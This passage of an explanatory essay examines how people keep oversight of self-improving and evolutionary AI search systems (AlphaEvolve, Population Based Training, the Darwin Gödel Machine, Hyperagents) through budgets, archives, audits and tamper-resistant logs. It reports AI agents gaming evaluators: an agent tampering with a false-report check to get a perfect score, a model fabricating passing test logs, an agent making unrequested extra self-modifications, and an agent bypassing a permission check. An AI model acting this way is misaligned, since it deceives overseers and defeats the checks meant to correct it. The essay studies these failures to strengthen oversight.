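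Bérczi worked this way, with about ten runs per problem instead of one long one, partly to close loopholes. In one project, programs had to reconstruct a graph from a set of copies, each missing a different point. The early harness compared graphs by a quick fingerprint, which two different graphs can share, so a program might have learned to match fingerprints without matching graphs. Bérczi switched to exact comparison, at least for the smaller graphs. The harness also shuffled the labels on every copy so that their order could not reveal the answer, and scored each graph by its worst result across five different shuffles. A program evolved under the stricter rule solved all 896 test cases for one family of graphs. Bérczi treats this as grounds for a conjecture, not as a proof.

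Such repairs were often necessary in a study by Bäuerle and colleagues, which followed 11 mathematicians for three months as they ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each. Before a run, they could test the rule on a small scale, and an automated critic checked it against a list of known loopholes. The critic caught many common flaws, but new ones still commonly emerged during the runs. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another said that closing the loopholes took "a lot of effort". The mathematicians typically began with short runs and used the results to revise the rule before starting runs of several days. Their work therefore grew with the number of revisions, not the number of programs.

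These mathematicians had advantages that other users may lack. They could ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help in a shared channel, and they had no strict limit on computing power, so they lost little by abandoning a run.

Each repair also depends on someone noticing that the rule has failed. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so users looked mostly at the score chart and at pictures of the best constructions. This shortcut is reasonable because when a flaw in the rule matters, the programs that exploit it usually rise to the top of the ranking, where checking the winners can expose it without anyone reading the rest. But the flaw may be much harder to see in a long scheduling program than in something a person can judge by eye, such as a packing of circles.

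Knowing what score is possible also helps. Georgiev and colleagues caught the triangle flaw because the area was smaller than Razborov's theorem allows. On an open problem, nobody has such a limit, so a flaw that improves the score slightly will look like a modest discovery.

Even a score that seems impossible may be right. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues believed to be the complete answer. This time the scoring rule was sound, and the researchers had overlooked a consequence of the requirement that the roots add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. If they had assumed the evaluator was wrong and tightened it until the surprising scores disappeared, they would have lost the result. To tell whether the error was in the evaluator or in their own reasoning, they had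 to work out why the winning polynomials scored so well.

After people fix the scoring rule, the archive still holds programs that scored well under the old one, along with their descendants. So the mathematicians usually restarted from a modified set-up. That was enough because a faulty construction does no damage in an archive. But if a company is already using the winning program, restarting the search does not undo what the program has done.

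## Population Based Training: who decides where the computing power goes

A scoring rule ranks the variants, and a second rule uses the ranking to decide how much computing time each one gets. DeepMind researchers automated that second step for neural networks in 2017 to spare engineers the chore of tuning training settings by hand. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the network's weights move after each error. Bad settings can waste weeks of computing, and the best values often change during training. Before that, engineers could test many settings in parallel and keep only the best run, or they could do one run after another and learn from each, which took much longer.

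### Weak networks copy strong ones

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) kept the parallel runs but shared results between them during training. They trained between 10 and 80 networks at once, each with its own settings, and compared them at intervals. In the version they recommend, the program overwrites a network in the bottom 20% with a copy of a random network from the top 20%, including its weights and settings. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 and resumes training.

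Here is one round with five invented networks and two settings. The exploration bonus rewards a network for trying varied actions.

| Network | Score | Learning rate | Exploration bonus | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 0.0020 | 0.010 | unchanged |
| B | 47 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | unchanged |
| C | 61 | 0.0010 | 0.020 | unchanged |
| D | 38 | 0.0040 | 0.010 | copy of C, with 0.0008 and 0.024 |
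| E | 55 | 0.0015 | 0.015 | unchanged |

Everything D had learned is gone. The round doubled the share of computing power used by C's lineage, from one of the five machines to two. If a member of that lineage ranked first and a network outside it ranked last in every round, the lineage would use all five machines after four rounds. No person approves these transfers, and no central program controls them, because each network's process needs only the scores, weights and settings of the others.

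On 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world, the best agents averaged 106% of the human score, against 93% for the same number of runs with random settings and no copying. In English-to-German translation, the method slightly beat a schedule that engineers had tuned extensively, and it arrived at similar learning rates.

Population Based Training selects networks by their current scores, so it favours whatever helps soonest. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules, in contrast, often keep the learning rate high for much of the training. As a result, the finished networks can be worse than those from a good manual schedule. Jaderberg and colleagues also got poorer and less predictable results with populations of ten or fewer, which can lose their variety too early.

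People still choose the measure of success, the number of networks, the settings that may vary and the time between comparisons. They can also keep a second measure out of the selection process, which takes no human time per variant. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained image generators, they used one quality score to decide which networks to copy and saved the standard score for the final report, so that the search could not overfit to it. Both scores improved.

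### Thirty players with their own rewards

A year later, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues let a population evolve its own rewards as well (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Their 30 agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents that received only the result learned nothing, because an agent takes thousands of actions in a match and can infer very little from the result about which actions helped.

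The researchers therefore gave each agent a table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. They chose the events and decided whether each was good or bad, but set the initial sizes of the rewards randomly between 0.1 and 10. Each agent learned from its own table. The outer process compared agents only by their estimated chance of winning, and replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, including their rewards. Each copied reward then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

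The rewards changed a lot over 450,000 games. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag carried a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture the flag both doubled, and the agents defended their base more. In a test without opponents, agents with evolved rewards scored 23 flags per match, against 14 for otherwise identical agents trained on the game's standard points. In matches against people, the full system's pairs captured an average of 16 more flags per game than human pairs.

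People gave up control of the sizes of the rewards and penalties but still set the goal of winning. They also kept control of the signs, because a change of 20% can't turn a penalty into a reward. No agent could end up rewarded for losing its own flag, however long the training ran and however many copies the process made.

Winning is an unusually reliable goal because the game always records who won. But it rewarded the agents only for winning under the conditions in which they played. Two professional game testers spent six hours on a single fixed map, studied the routes the agents used most, and then beat the agents consistently. When the map changed every game, as in training, the testers won only 25% of the time.

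### Judging an agent by its descendants

Copying whatever scores well now is short-sighted, and *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) addresses this problem. The method grows a family tree of coding agents from one ancestor. At each step, either an agent edits its own code to make a child, or an existing agent attempts one more test task.

Earlier systems of this kind, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, favour parents with high test scores. But an agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide to the best score among its descendants. Across two earlier systems and two benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44. Wang and colleagues therefore pool the results of an agent's whole clade, which is a biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants:

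$$\text{estimate for an agent} = \frac{\text{tasks passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the agent and its descendants}}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 8 of 40. Agent B passes 8 of 20, and its descendants pass 26 of 40. A's own score is higher, at 60% to 40%, but B leads by 57% to 33% when each agent's results are pooled with its descendants' results. B is therefore more likely to become a parent again. The choice is partly random, to give agents with few results a chance, and becomes less random as the budget runs out. The pooled estimate still had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best later score when Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the calculation.

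The other half of the name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true long-term value of each clade could imitate the Gödel machine, provided that proofs require no resources, tests are repeatable and only the final agent matters. Their own system only estimates this value, so their proof explains the design but doesn't guarantee the results.

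| After 800 test attempts | Bug fixes, 60 tasks | Computing time (CPU-hours) | Polyglot exercises | Computing time (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The bug fixes come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The saving in computing time is more impressive than the scores, since the newer system's lead on the bug fixes is two tasks out of 60. In a larger run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. These runs used models from 2025, and the experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

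No person chose the parents, but the designers fixed the first agent, the test tasks, the language models, the number of attempts, a time limit of one hour per agent (five in the larger run) and a sealed-off environment beforehand. They also limited how fast the population may grow. The system makes a new agent only while the number of agents does not exceed the number of test attempts so far, raised to the power 0.6. That allows about 55 agents after 800 attempts and 220 after 8,000, so ten times as many attempts allow only about four times as many agents. Raising the exponent would let the system make more agents but test each one less.

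### Budgets, shares and ceilings

People can make three decisions about computing power, which require different amounts of knowledge. One is how large to make the total budget. This single number limits every lineage at once, and people can enforce it without examining any variant.

The rule for dividing the computing budget is also a single decision, but whoever writes it has to foresee which lineages it will deprive of computing power. Replacing the bottom 20% cuts off lineages that improve slowly at first. The pooled estimate protects such a lineage only once it has successful descendants.

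A grant is an exception for one lineage, such as extra machine time for an odd agent that scores badly but might lead to better ones. Neither Population Based Training nor the Huxley-Gödel Machine includes grants. Somebody has to look at the agents to make grants well. The expert in the EvoMaestro demonstration took about five minutes per program. At that pace, looking once at each of 220 agents would take about 18 hours, and the case for a grant may change with every new result.

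A ceiling on any one lineage's share is a middle way, because it protects the minority without anyone picking favourites. Suppose the budget pays for 1,000 variants per round. Two lineages start with 500 each, and one gains 10% on the other every round. After *t* rounds, the leader's share is

$$\frac{1.1^t}{1+1.1^t}.$$

| Round | Leader, no ceiling | Other lineage, no ceiling | Other lineage, 60% ceiling |
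|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 594 | 406 | 406 |
| 10 | 722 | 278 | 400 |
| 25 | 916 | 84 | 400 |
| 50 | 992 | 8 | 400 |

Without a ceiling, a modest advantage is enough for the leader to hold about 92% of the variants after 25 rounds. The ceiling takes effect in round five and keeps the other lineage at 400 variants from then on, regardless of scores. This preserves a sizeable alternative to return to if the leader is ahead because it exploits a flaw in the scoring rule. But if the leader is actually better, it has about a third fewer variants at round 25 than it would without the ceiling. The system cannot detect which case applies.

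People also have to define what counts as a lineage. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, every agent descends from the first one, so a ceiling on that agent's clade would make no sense. People would have to decide where in the tree to start counting. Crossovers make this harder. In the delivery example, P10 had both P5 and P7 as parents, so its machine time could count against either branch.

### Faster search under a faulty criterion

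Lo and Zhao's model helps quantify the value of the surviving minority. Individuals choose between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and individuals who chose the other have no offspring. A lineage whose members always choose the same action will eventually die out, so the best strategy is to match the odds. If action A succeeds 60% of the time, 60% of the lineage should choose it. The shortfall is the growth a lineage loses by choosing in any other proportion.

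Lo and Zhao then change the odds for action A from 40% to 60%, when one individual in 10,000 already behaves correctly. If correct behavior spreads only because that lineage outbreeds the rest, the population takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of its shortfall. If individuals learn, and pass on a correction of a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, it takes 22 generations. Adding a search with just one variant per generation reduces this to 6.2. Population Based Training has the kind of inheritance assumed in the learning case, since a copy keeps what the original network learned.

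With a faulty evaluator, more variants only bring the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner, and people who check real results only in the early generations can miss the mistake. Suppose the evaluator's target is 50% when the right answer is 60%. The searching lineage starts at 40%, so its true shortfall at first drops by three quarters, from 0.081 to 0.020. Then the true improvement stops, but the score keeps improving. With a target of 30%, the true shortfall more than doubles, from 0.081 to 0.192, while the score improves.

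The correct lineage recovers by outbreeding the other on real results, so its starting share matters. With the 50% target, it gains about 2% per generation on the other lineage once the other has settled. Starting from 8%, the share it would hold after 25 rounds without a ceiling, it would need about 118 generations on average to match the other's share. Starting from the 40% that the ceiling preserves, it would need about 20. The ceiling keeps the correct lineage alive but does not promote it, so it is useful only if people eventually begin to divide the budget by real results.

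The model has no mutation, so a correct lineage that dies out never comes back. It also assumes that an outside evaluator judges the variants, that every attempt moves towards its target, and that neither the ability to learn nor the criterion changes over time. Lo and Zhao expect that systems which also improve their own search could speed up further, but a better search does not correct the target.

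A smaller search budget would give the people in charge little extra time to notice a wrong target. In the simulations with a correct target, cutting the number of variants per generation from twenty to one lengthened the search by only about two and a half generations, and the search approaches a wrong target just as fast.

### How a budget loosens

A fixed budget in money also becomes a weaker limit as prices fall. If the price of making and testing a variant halves five times, the same budget pays for 32 times as many variants. Lo and Zhao prove that, in their model, an agent that sets its own search effort to minimise cost makes at least as many variants when prices fall.

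Setting a limit in test attempts instead of dollars removes the effect of price changes, but not the effect of better methods. With the same 800 attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored slightly higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine on both benchmarks. A limit that allows a population only modest gains with one method may allow larger gains with the next.

Some newer designs make little use of the test attempts that such a budget counts. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a judge compares agents before any of their test tasks have finished. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that evolve without any benchmark results, so a cap on test attempts would not limit them. When Wang and colleagues read their agents' code by hand, they found that one agent had rewritten itself to make several self-modifications each time the system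 requested one. A cap on the number of children would have missed the extra changes, though the time limit still applied.

Computing time is therefore the safer unit, provided that the agents can't change the limit. *SelfSearch* (2026) keeps resource limits and model settings outside the code that its agents may edit. Developers could base the limit on how many agents people can review. If three reviewers can each examine 40 agents a week, a limit of 120 new agents a week lets them examine every one, however cheap the machines become. The pace of human review would then limit the search, as human participation did in Picbreeder, and a developer with idle machines would always have a reason to raise the limit.

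## Darwin Gödel Machine: reading the archive of variants

A reviewer judging an agent needs to know what its code does and where each part came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps this information for a population of coding agents that edit their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or about six a day, which is few enough for one person to look at them all.

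### How an agent joins the archive

The run started with a single agent, made of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and Python code that let the model run commands and edit files. The model never changed, and the agents could rewrite only the code, which contained the tools, the prompts and the steps for working through a task.

In each of the 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from the archive. A second model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code to create a new agent.

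Testing every agent thoroughly would cost too much, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages. A new agent first attempts 10 problems from SWE-bench Verified. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50. Agents that solve more than 40% of these 60 problems and rank among the top two in the archive get 140 more.

An agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. The system discards the rest, which came to almost half of the 80. Any agent in the archive can become a parent unless its score is perfect. If an agent has solved a share α of its problems and has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight is

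$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

The chance that the system picks it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. With three invented agents, it works out like this:

| Agent | Problems solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the next parent |
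|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

A scores higher than B, but B is the most likely parent because the system has already tried four changes to A. Even C has about a one in nine chance of being chosen.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench problems, against 20.0% for the original. The two differ by six changes. The first three let the agent reject empty solutions and try again, view selected lines of a file, and replace one passage instead of overwriting the whole file. The later three made it summarise long conversations, generate several solutions and keep the one that did best in tests, and look at its earlier attempts before making another.

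Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without an archive, the system hardly improved on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Polyglot is much cheaper to run. Three runs of the full system on it averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the system's lead there is unlikely to be due to chance.

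### What the safeguards let people do

No one approved the changes during the run. The researchers controlled it through limits they set beforehand and records they could read.

Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access, so people could see what it did with little risk of damage. But the repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine* includes a warning that untrusted, model-written code may behave destructively even when it is not overtly malicious.

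Time limits stop an agent that gets stuck or uses too many resources, so nobody has to watch for this. They apply to each execution, and stopping a whole run is a separate control.

The agents also could not edit the part of the system that maintains the archive and picks the parents, so anyone who read the selection rule before the run knew it would still apply in iteration 80. Zhang and colleagues say they kept this part fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they suggest letting agents edit it in future. Hyperagents, a successor, already makes the modification procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

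The archive records each agent's parent, code change and test results. A person can use it to find the iteration in which a fault appeared, list the descendants that inherited it, and go back to the last version without it.

Zhang and colleagues checked these records for hard-coded benchmark answers, which the model that proposed the improvements could have suggested because it had access to the hidden tests. They read logs and code changes by hand and saw no sign of this. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, where memorised SWE-bench answers would not have helped, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

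### The cost of deleting weak agents

Deleting poor variants would help control an archive by leaving less to read and preventing bad agents from having descendants, but it can also remove the ancestors of good agents. If a person or a rule had deleted every agent that scored below its parent, the best SWE-bench agent would never have existed, because its lineage includes two such agents, at iterations 4 and 56.

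The search might have found another route to 50%, but this would probably have been hard, since the version that always modified the best agent so far reached only 39.7%. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, likewise credits some low-scoring ancestors with features that led to large gains in their descendants.

A low score is weak grounds for deleting an agent, for at least two reasons. First, a good idea can start with a poor implementation. Several agents in the archive tried to build a more precise editing tool, and their scores differed greatly depending on how they did it. Second, the scores are noisy. For an agent that solves 40% of problems on average, a test on 60 problems has a standard error of about six percentage points, so an agent can easily score below its parent without being any worse.

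The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps unpromising agents by rule, whereas Picbreeder's users kept the crescent image that led to the skull because they liked it. People can still remove an agent for what its code does, such as disabling a safety check. This protects the search better than removing agents that fall below a cut-off score, but someone has to read the code first.

### An agent with a perfect score

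Reading the code mattered most in a smaller experiment on false reports. In very long conversations, the language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not. In Sakana AI's example, it produced a log showing passing results for tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the model worked from, and the model went on as if its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that no longer produced false reports. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench problems, because a model that makes false reports on one problem is likely to make them on others. For each problem, an agent could earn one point for a log without false reports, and up to one more if the model used a real tool every time the agent called it. The final score was the average across problems, with a maximum of 2. An automatic check searched the logs for false reports. The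 researchers hid the check's code from the agents because the agents cheated more often when they could see it.

After 150 iterations, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67, and agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original. Agent 114 had interfered with the check, against its instructions, and had not solved the problem of false reports.

Agent 96 had made real progress. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use, and later ones tried remedies such as deleting claims about tools the agent had not called. The agent that cheated still scored higher, so anyone who selected by score alone would have chosen it. Sakana AI credits the traceable lineage for the quick discovery of the cheating.

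However, the conditions were favourable. The readers had only two changes to examine in Agent 114, and they had written the check themselves, so they knew what an attack on it would look like. A fault in an unfamiliar part of a long program could be much harder to recognise.

### From 80 agents to 80,000

Reading 80 agents at five minutes each, roughly the pace of the expert in the EvoMaestro demonstration, takes less than seven hours, or about half an hour a day over two weeks. If the same system made 80,000 agents in two weeks, reading them all would take more than 6,600 hours, which is full-time work for over 80 people during those two weeks.

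The alternative is to read a sample. Suppose that people read a random fraction *f* of the archive, that *k* agents share a fault, and that a reader always recognises it. Each faulty agent escapes the sample with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of seeing at least one of them is about

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Here is what 80 readings achieve when five agents share the fault:

| Agents in the archive | Fraction read | Chance of seeing the fault |
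|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 100% |
| 800 | 10% | 41% |
| 8,000 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 80,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

People who read for a day are certain to find the fault in the small archive but will almost certainly miss it in the large one. To have a 95% chance of finding it among 80,000 agents, they would have to read about 45% of them, or 36,000 agents, which would take 3,000 hours.

Sampling works much better if the fault spreads as the archive grows. Five agents out of 80 is 6.25%, and the same share of 80,000 is 5,000 agents. Reading 80 agents at random from the larger archive would then have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one with the fault. Inheritance can help readers here, because a fault that raises an agent's score tends to be passed on to many descendants. Random sampling is a reasonable way to find out what is common in a population, but it is likely to miss a rare agent that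 could do serious harm.

A language model could read every change instead. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had GPT 5.6 Luna, an inexpensive model, check the released records of the Darwin Gödel Machine for "tampering", one iteration at a time. Tampering here means changes that make an agent look better or break a rule, such as those on permissions and records, without making the agent more capable. The model flagged well over half of the iterations.

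Zhang and colleagues had found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. The two findings are compatible, because tampering here doesn't require bad intent and includes minor failures, such as an incomplete record. In a trial with planted faults, the model located about three quarters of them and wrongly flagged roughly one in sixteen harmless edits. A larger model from the same family wrote the faults, so the trial may not show how well the smaller model finds faults that arise naturally.

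At the prices in that trial, using the model to audit 80,000 changes would cost about $350. But people would still have to decide which of its warnings matter. If it flagged half of the changes, checking those 40,000 cases at five minutes each would take more than 3,000 hours.

### Reading only the lineage that matters

People rarely need to understand a whole archive. A company that wants to use one agent can read that agent's lineage and ignore the other branches. For the best SWE-bench agent, the lineage is the original code and six changes, which would take about half an hour to read, compared with nearly seven hours for all 80 agents.

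The saving can grow with the archive. If every agent had two children, an archive of 80,000 would be about 16 generations deep, so any one agent's lineage would contain at most 16 changes. Real family trees are less even, and some lineages get long. The average published image on Picbreeder had gone through 151 generations. Still, the amount of reading depends much more on how many agents people want to use and how long their lineages are than on how many agents the system has made.

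This method comes too late if an agent does harm during testing, before anyone considers using it. It can also miss warning signs in other branches. If Zhang and colleagues had picked agent 96 and read only its lineage, they would not have learned that another agent had defeated their check, and they might have trusted the same check in the next run.

Faults can also spread outside the line of descent. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that one system can pass unsafe behaviour to another through training data, shared memories or reusable skills. They propose recording these connections as well as parentage. They also caution that a shared fault doesn't prove inheritance, since two agents may have picked it up separately. People have to test the descendants to establish how the fault reached them.

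A reviewer who checks one change at a time may miss what several do together. One change might let an agent save notes for later tasks, and another might let it run saved text as code. Each could look harmless alone, but together they could let the agent run its own notes as code in later tasks. Reviewers therefore need to examine the finished agent as well as the changes that produced it.

### Undoing an inherited fault

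After finding a fault, people can remove the agent that introduced it, along with its descendants, and resume from the parent. In the delivery example, they would remove P7, P8 and P10 and continue with the rest. The longer the fault has gone unnoticed, the more good work they lose. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Wang, Zhang and Shao found that some flagged changes from the first ten iterations survived in the final best agents. Resuming from before those changes would discard almost the whole lineage.

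People could instead repair the latest agent and keep its other improvements. They would then need to make the same repair to every other agent with the fault, or those agents could pass it on again. Removing the original cause may not be enough either. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that gets around a permission check once and saves the method as a reusable skill, which remains after someone removes the input that led to it.

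Restoring old code is easy when the archive has a copy, but an agent may also have changed files, settings or connections outside its code. In *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote modifications of this kind for 600 tasks, and instructions for undoing them. The modifications improved the agent in 478 cases, but in 197 of those (about 41%) the instructions did not reliably restore the earlier state across a range of test situations.

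Undoing a change requires a record of the earlier state. In one example, an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. Its settings then contain only the number 60, so nobody can restore the old value unless something saved it first. Many of the failures occurred because the available undo commands did not cover what the agent had changed. With a wider set of commands, a solver with access to the earlier states could reverse 191 of the 197 cases.

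A company that has put an agent to work can restore the agent's old code, but this will not recover data the agent has deleted or recall messages it has sent. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty because they kept their agents in sandboxes and never used them for real work.

### Records that agents cannot alter

All of this depends on accurate records, and a population that edits its own code may also edit the code that keeps them. In the audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao, almost a third of the findings for the Darwin Gödel Machine concerned record-keeping. If a change makes the log leave out failed attempts, readers will be misled whether or not the agent intended to deceive them.

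*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most ordinary agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Another technique is to include a short digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that if someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

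These techniques can show that an entry has not changed since it was written, but they cannot show that it was true, so a tamper-proof log can still contain a false test report. The program that runs the tests should therefore write the results directly into the log, without relying on the agent's account of them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related rule from compliance work, which is to create each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end.

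A log also has to connect events in a way people can use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that most work on tracing information produces static logs, and that few systems maintain a lineage people can search and prune. A complete list of 80,000 code changes would help little if nobody could find the 16 that led to a particular agent.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed program outside the agents' control kept a searchable archive of their lineage. Agent 114 could change what the automatic check found in its logs, but it could not remove the code change from its history. Separating the archive from the agents takes the same human effort for 80 agents as for 80,000, and it has to be done before the run begins, because nobody can recover a record that the agents have already altered.

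## Hyperagents: letting the system rewrite how it improves itself

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code, but people had written the prompt used to choose what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents edit this step too.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing a paper, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase, and it can read past test results and the number of iterations left. Each new hyperagent inherits its parent's meta agent, including any edits the parent made to it, and uses it to make its own children.

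The researchers wanted a system that also works outside coding. An agent that gets better at fixing bugs probably also gets better at editing itself, but one that gets better at writing poetry may not. The older system therefore needs people to adapt its prompt to each new kind of task. Adding a third layer to improve the meta agent would not help, because something would have to improve that layer too.

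### Where the boundary lies

Zhang and colleagues list what the agents could edit and what stayed fixed. Sorted by leverage point, the list looks like this:

| Leverage point | Fixed | Editable by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criterion | Evaluator and task data | Nothing |
| Computing power | Number of iterations, time limit for each | Number of model calls and retries within an iteration |
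| Inspecting the archive | Not on the list | The agents' own memory and logs |
| Choosing parents and changes | Parent selection, except in one experiment | The procedure for proposing changes |
| Stopping | Number of iterations, time limit for each | Nothing |

The language model also stayed fixed. The agents could edit everything else that affects how they solve tasks, such as their prompts and tools.

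People gave up more control over computing power than the table shows. Each iteration is one opportunity to make a new agent, and it can use a little computing power or a lot. Some meta agents learned to plan around the number of iterations left, making ambitious changes early and cautious ones late. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an agent could run a whole evolutionary search inside one iteration. Only the time limit would restrain this search, as with the Huxley-Gödel agent that made several changes at each request.

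### The price of a fixed procedure

The main experiments gave each system two tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agents had to write a new reward function that would get the robot's body as high as possible, which requires jumping.

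Each method had five runs of 100 iterations. These are the median test scores:

| System | Procedure for proposing changes | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | People wrote it for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised | People adapted it to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | The first meta agent, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.213 |
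| Full Hyperagents | Agents rewrote it | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The last two rows are weak evidence that a fixed procedure performs much worse. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and the fixed meta agent usually failed to repair this. An agent that gives correctly formatted answers can score about 0.5 without any judgment. One evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. Much of the rise from zero to 0.710 therefore comes from learning to format answers correctly. The fixed meta agent also had only its one-line instruction, so we can't infer much from its result about what a carefully written procedure can do.

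The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.120 lower on paper review and 0.024 lower on robot rewards, and neither difference was statistically significant. However, the test that Zhang and colleagues used could easily miss real differences of this size. With five pairs of runs, it can reach the usual threshold only if the same system scores higher in all five.

The customisation looks modest. The new prompt adds the task agent's code and replaces the software bug, attempted fix and test results with a task description and a report. People write it once for each kind of task, however many agents the run makes. On this evidence, keeping the procedure under human control requires one prompt per kind of task and may reduce performance somewhat. In coding, where the original prompt needed no adapting, there was no such reduction. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%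 on the full Polyglot benchmark, and the Darwin Gödel Machine from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The work adds up for someone with many kinds of tasks, and an evolved procedure has an advantage there. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the runs above and had them improve an agent for the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the median gain in score was 0.620, compared with 0.0 for both the first meta agent and agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine runs. Part of the gain again came from fixing the output format.

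In this experiment, the researchers kept the transferred meta agents fixed for all 50 iterations. When they also transferred the task agent, the best graders scored 0.630, about the same as the 0.610 that fully editable hyperagents reached from scratch in 200 iterations. An evolved procedure can therefore remain useful after people freeze it. People could let agents develop a procedure, read it once, and then use it unchanged to make any number of variants. Nobody has tested how well people can judge such a procedure by reading it.

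### Agents that choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for selecting parents. The initial rule picked parents at random, and each iteration used the rule from the newest agent in the archive. Averaged over the two tasks, test scores were 0.428 with random selection throughout, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the researchers' formula. The differences were not statistically significant, so the agents' rules may be no better than random selection.

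In every run, the agents soon reinvented a standard method that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to agents with few children:

$$\text{priority} = \text{score} + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{all children}+1)}{\text{own children}+1}}.$$

Suppose the archive records 20 children in total and the weight *w* is 1. An agent with a score of 0.8 and nine children has a priority of 1.35. An agent with a score of 0.5 and no children has a priority of 2.24, so it goes first. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and several runs increased the weight when progress stalled.

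People gained nothing measurable by handing over this control, and their oversight became harder because the agents' rules, unlike the researchers' formula, differed between runs and changed within them. A fault in the newest agent's rule also affects every lineage at once, including those that did not inherit its code. People would have to enforce any ban on an agent having children, or any limit on a lineage's share of the machines, outside the code that agents can edit.

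### If the agents could also edit the evaluation

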